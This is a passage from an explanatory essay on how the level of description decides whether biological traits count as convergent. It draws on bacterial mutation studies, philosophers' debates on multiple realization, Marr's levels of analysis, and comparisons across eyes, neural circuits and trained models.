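Whether two structures count as convergent depends on how biologists describe them. Human and octopus eyes both detect light and form an image, and both have one lens and one retina, but their main photoreceptors use opsins from different branches of the opsin family. Their common ancestor could probably detect light but not form an image, so the two lineages inherited light detection and evolved image formation independently. Biologists who choose the description after seeing the eyes can therefore choose whether the eyes count as convergent.

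### Smaller parts and finer detail

The level of organization is the kind of thing biologists compare, such as genes, cells, organs or behaviour, while the degree of abstraction is how much detail a description leaves out. Powell and Mariscal's example of blubber and insulation concerns abstraction, because both traits are at the same level of organization. They also contrast predicting that organisms will evolve a covering that conserves heat with predicting that organisms will evolve some way to keep a viable internal temperature. Only a limited set of structures would satisfy the first prediction, while fur, shivering and basking in the sun would all satisfy the second.

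Describing two animals' traits in more detail at the same level of organization can never create a match, because any two animals that share a specific trait, such as blubber, already share the more general one, insulation. Comparing smaller parts can reveal a match between structures that differ as wholes. A fly's compound eye and a mouse's camera eye are different organs, but the gene Pax6 helps start the development of both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reports that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice similarly use the same chain of molecular signals to turn short-term memories into long-term ones, despite having very different brains.

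Speed and Arbuckle list seven levels at which a trait can converge, using camouflage as their example. The highest level is function, which here is avoiding detection. The second is the general mechanism, such as transparency or matching the background. The next two are the light the animal's surface reflects and the pigments that produce the colour, and the lowest three are development, proteins and genes. Camouflage is almost certainly convergent in function across many animals, but its mechanism varies widely, partly because habitats favour different ones. Transparency, for example, works better in water than on land.

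### The cost of a coarse description

As with streamlining, a coarse description makes repetition common but almost uninformative, while a very fine one can make it too rare to notice. An experiment with bacteria makes this trade-off measurable. For *The Molecular Diversity of Adaptive Convergence* (2012), Tenaillon, Rodríguez-Verdugo and colleagues grew 115 populations of *E. coli* at 42.2°C for 2,000 generations and sequenced one genome from each. They found 1,331 mutations, about 12 per genome.

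A summary of *The Molecular Diversity of Adaptive Convergence* gives the average overlap between two strains at several levels. The coarsest level sorts frequently mutated genes into ten functional units. The last column is a rough estimate of the overlap if mutations fell evenly across the genome's 4.6 million DNA letters, its roughly 4,300 genes or the ten units:

| What two strains have in common | Average overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
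|---|---|---|
| The same mutation | 2.6% | 0.0003% |
| A mutation in the same gene | 20% | 0.3% |
| A mutation in the same functional unit | 31.5% | 22% to 36% |

(The range for functional units depends on whether the overlap is a share of one strain's units or of all the units mutated in either strain.)

Identical mutations were rare, but they were about 10,000 times as common as chance predicts. Although overlap between functional units was the highest of the three levels, it was about what chance would produce. More than a third of all mutations fell within the units, which is still some evidence of convergence. However, the team sorted only genes with more than five mutations into units, so the choice of units depended on the result.

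Some places in a genome mutate more often than others, which could explain some of the identical mutations. But every mutation that left the protein unchanged occurred in only one strain, which is evidence against this explanation. The gene seems the most useful level for most purposes, because a fifth of mutated genes is a large enough share to be worth explaining and is about 70 times the share expected by chance.

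### Similar form from different machinery

Speed and Arbuckle propose that the most constrained traits are those that match across many environments in mechanism, physical properties and chemistry, as well as in function. Powell and Mariscal add that a specific structure is more likely to be repeatable if lineages built it through different molecular and developmental pathways. Their example is the ear. Insects have evolved ears with a vibrating drum more than 20 times, and vertebrates evolved a similar structure through very different developmental pathways.

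These proposals are compatible when two structures have the same form but differ in development and genes, and they conflict when the structures also differ in chemistry. Fish and squid, for example, both have graded lenses but make them mostly from unrelated proteins. On Speed and Arbuckle's scale, the case would count as more constrained if the proteins also matched. But the mismatch is better support for the claim that underwater vision requires a graded lens, because it makes it unlikely that the gradient is a by-product of one inherited protein. It also shows that the task does not require one particular protein.

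Close relatives often use the same genes to evolve the same trait. Speed and Arbuckle describe a study by Conte and colleagues, who estimated how often populations that evolved the same trait had used the same gene. The estimate was 32% in studies that searched the whole genome and 55% in studies that tested genes the researchers already suspected. The second estimate may be higher because researchers tend to suspect genes that have been involved before. Only 25 studies, out of more than 1,600 papers, met the inclusion criteria.

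### When a difference counts

Philosophers have had a similar argument about minds since the 1960s. Multiple realization means that different physical structures can produce the same kind of state or do the same job. Hilary Putnam used it in *The nature of mental states* (1975, first published in 1967) to argue against the theory that every kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. If pain were one physical state of the brain, mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be in that state whenever they were in pain, and no creature incapable of pain could be in it. The theory covers every mental state, so a single counterexample would refute it. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly likely that hunger has a different physical basis in octopuses than in mammals.

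Hilary Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, defined by how it relates to an animal's inputs, behaviour and other states. But he acknowledged that animals seem alike at this coarse level partly because of how we identify the states. We would not call an animal thirsty unless it tried to drink and then stopped when it had drunk enough.

Putnam also saw that convergent evolution could count against his view. He wrote that octopuses and mammals had evolved "virtually identical structures" in their eyes from different kinds of cells, so evolution might conceivably always produce the same physical basis for pain. Mark Couch, a later critic, argued that octopus and primate eyes have different structures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he noted that they differ in their pigments, retinas and focusing, and therefore respond to different stimuli at different speeds.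 He concluded that the eyes are not a case of multiple realization, because their functions are similar but not identical. The two philosophers disagreed about whether the structures are the same largely because they described the eyes in different amounts of detail.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that supporters of multiple realization describe mental states coarsely, so that people and octopuses share them, but describe brains finely, so that almost any difference counts. If both are described in the same detail, they argued, the mental and neural categories match across species. A mismatch in detail can also create apparent convergence, if biologists describe structures coarsely and tasks finely.

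Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that a difference between structures counts only if it affects how they do their job. By this test, corkscrews of different colours are not different ways of pulling a cork, and neither are steel and aluminium corkscrews, because both are rigid enough. He then posed a dilemma. If two structures share most of the properties that matter to the job, they are not really different. If they share few, as with camera eyes and compound eyes, there is little to say about both except that they do the same job.

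Rosenberg (2001) replied that whatever produces multiple realization in nature also produces differences that matter causally. Carl Gillett objected that Shapiro had considered only properties of the whole object, although a property of the whole can depend on different properties of its parts. Steel and aluminium corkscrews, for instance, are made of different atoms, which could make them rigid in different ways. Whether the difference in metal counts as a difference in realization may therefore depend on the level of organization at which the corkscrews are compared.

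Thomas Polger and Shapiro later made the criterion more precise. In the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017), they say that two types of thing are different realizations of the same kind if they meet four conditions:

- One system of classification puts them in the same kind.
- Another puts them in different kinds.
- The features that separate them in the second system are among those that unite them in the first.
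- The differences go beyond ordinary variation within the shared kind.

Digital and analogue watches pass, because they keep time with different mechanisms. Two analogue watches whose minute hands differ slightly in length fail, because that difference is ordinary variation. An hourglass also fails, because it is not enough like a watch.

By these conditions, a scallop's mirror and a squid's lens are different ways of forming an image, because the mirror and the lens are what form it. The lens proteins of squid and fish probably count as the same way of focusing light if they produce the same gradient. Their photoreceptors are better candidates for different ways of detecting light, because they differ in the chemical process that detects it. Polger and Shapiro think many supposed cases of multiple realization, including those based on convergent evolution, don't meet these conditions, though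 they accept that some may. They also admit that it is hard to say exactly how similar or different two things must be.

### What a task could force

The neuroscientist David Marr provided another way to state what a task requires. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, described four levels at which to understand the nervous system, which he later reduced to three. The three levels are the computation, which is what the system works out, the algorithm, which is the procedure it uses, and the implementation, which is the physical mechanism that carries it out.

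Suppose an animal facing 350° turns by another 20°. The computation is to add the turn to the heading, which gives 10°. One algorithm stores the heading as a single number, adds 20 and subtracts 360. Another stores the cosine and sine of the heading, *x* and *y*, and updates them after a turn of δ:

new *x* = *x* cos δ − *y* sin δ

new *y* = *x* sin δ + *y* cos δ

A ring attractor uses a third algorithm, which moves a bump of activity around a loop. Neurons or transistors could carry out any of the three algorithms.

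Marr wrote that the problem generally determines the computation, the mechanisms depend on the available hardware, and the algorithm depends on both the problem and the hardware. If he is right, a task is most likely to force the computation and least likely to force the mechanism, which depends on what a lineage has inherited.

However, the claim that a task forces a computation can be trivial. Any system that keeps track of heading must compute heading in some form. The claim has more content if researchers define the task by behaviour, such as getting home. An ant can get home by adding up its movements or by following a scent trail, so the task does not force either computation. For a task like tracking heading, the interesting claim is that nearly every system must use the same algorithm or mechanism. If two lineages with very different hardware share an algorithm, their hardware is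 less likely to explain the similarity, just as inheritance is less likely to explain the graded lens when the lens proteins are unrelated.

### Four cases compared

The main cases match at different levels. In the table, the second column gives the finest description at which the evidence supports a match:

| Case | Finest supported match | Marr's level | Where the match ends or becomes uncertain | What they already shared |
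|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes of fish and squid | A lens with a graded refractive index that focuses light onto a retina | Mechanism | Lens proteins, main photoreceptors, direction of the retina | Pax6 and probably both kinds of photoreceptor |
| Prestin in bats and toothed whales | The same amino acids at a few positions, some of which change the protein's response to voltage | Mechanism | Most other hearing genes | The protein and the hair cells that use it |
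| Head-direction circuits in flies and zebrafish | One bump of activity that persists in darkness and moves when the animal turns or tries to turn | Algorithm | Pattern of inhibition, location in the brain, and perhaps how the bump moves | Uncertain, possibly the circuit itself |
| Representations in vision and language models | Broad groups of inputs that stay close together | Algorithm, but only in outline | Close neighbours and exact distances | Some training data, and people's choices of images and captions |

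Marr's levels fit the eye only loosely, because a lens bends light without computing anything. They still help to separate the optical design that convergent eyes share from the materials, which differ.

Prestin has the finest match, but both lineages inherited the protein, so the match is poor evidence of what echolocation requires. The graded lens is a coarser match but better evidence, because it is less likely to have been inherited. The match between the fly and zebrafish heading circuits would also be strong evidence if they had evolved separately, since they use such different connections. For the trained networks, the match is so coarse that many different arrangements of the inputs would satisfy it.

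### Choosing the level fairly

Researchers who state the level in advance cannot pick it to suit the result, but they can still choose badly. With the heated bacteria, a team would have found little overlap if it had committed to counting identical mutations, but plenty if it had committed to the ten functional units. It is safer to commit to several levels and calculate the overlap expected by chance at each.

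A theory of the task can identify which differences ought to matter. Optics, for example, predicts that underwater lenses that evolved separately will have matching gradients of refractive index if they have to form a sharp, bright image, but their proteins can differ. This method depends on the quality of the theory. In some models of grid cells, the training target already contained a preferred spacing, so the theory included part of the structure it was supposed to explain.

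One can test whether a difference matters by changing one part at a time. Replacing one lens protein with another that gives the same refractive index and transparency should not affect focusing. Two of the jaw linkages described earlier have the same kinematic transmission, 0.80, but giving the first the second's longer nasal bone, with its other bars unchanged, would raise its transmission to 1.30. The difference in length therefore matters, even though the two complete jaws perform equally well.

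Researchers who compared only complete jaws would miss this. If they counted all structures that perform equally well as the same, every task would appear to force its structure. Shapiro's criterion avoids this problem because it concerns how a structure does its job, not just how well.

The result of such an experiment also depends on which aspect of performance researchers measure. In the models of insect compasses, for example, the fly and locust circuits could both hold a heading, but the fly circuit settled on a new one faster. The two circuits could count as the same if the task is to hold a heading, but might not if it is to switch headings within a set time. Researchers therefore need to specify the required performance before they compare the circuits.
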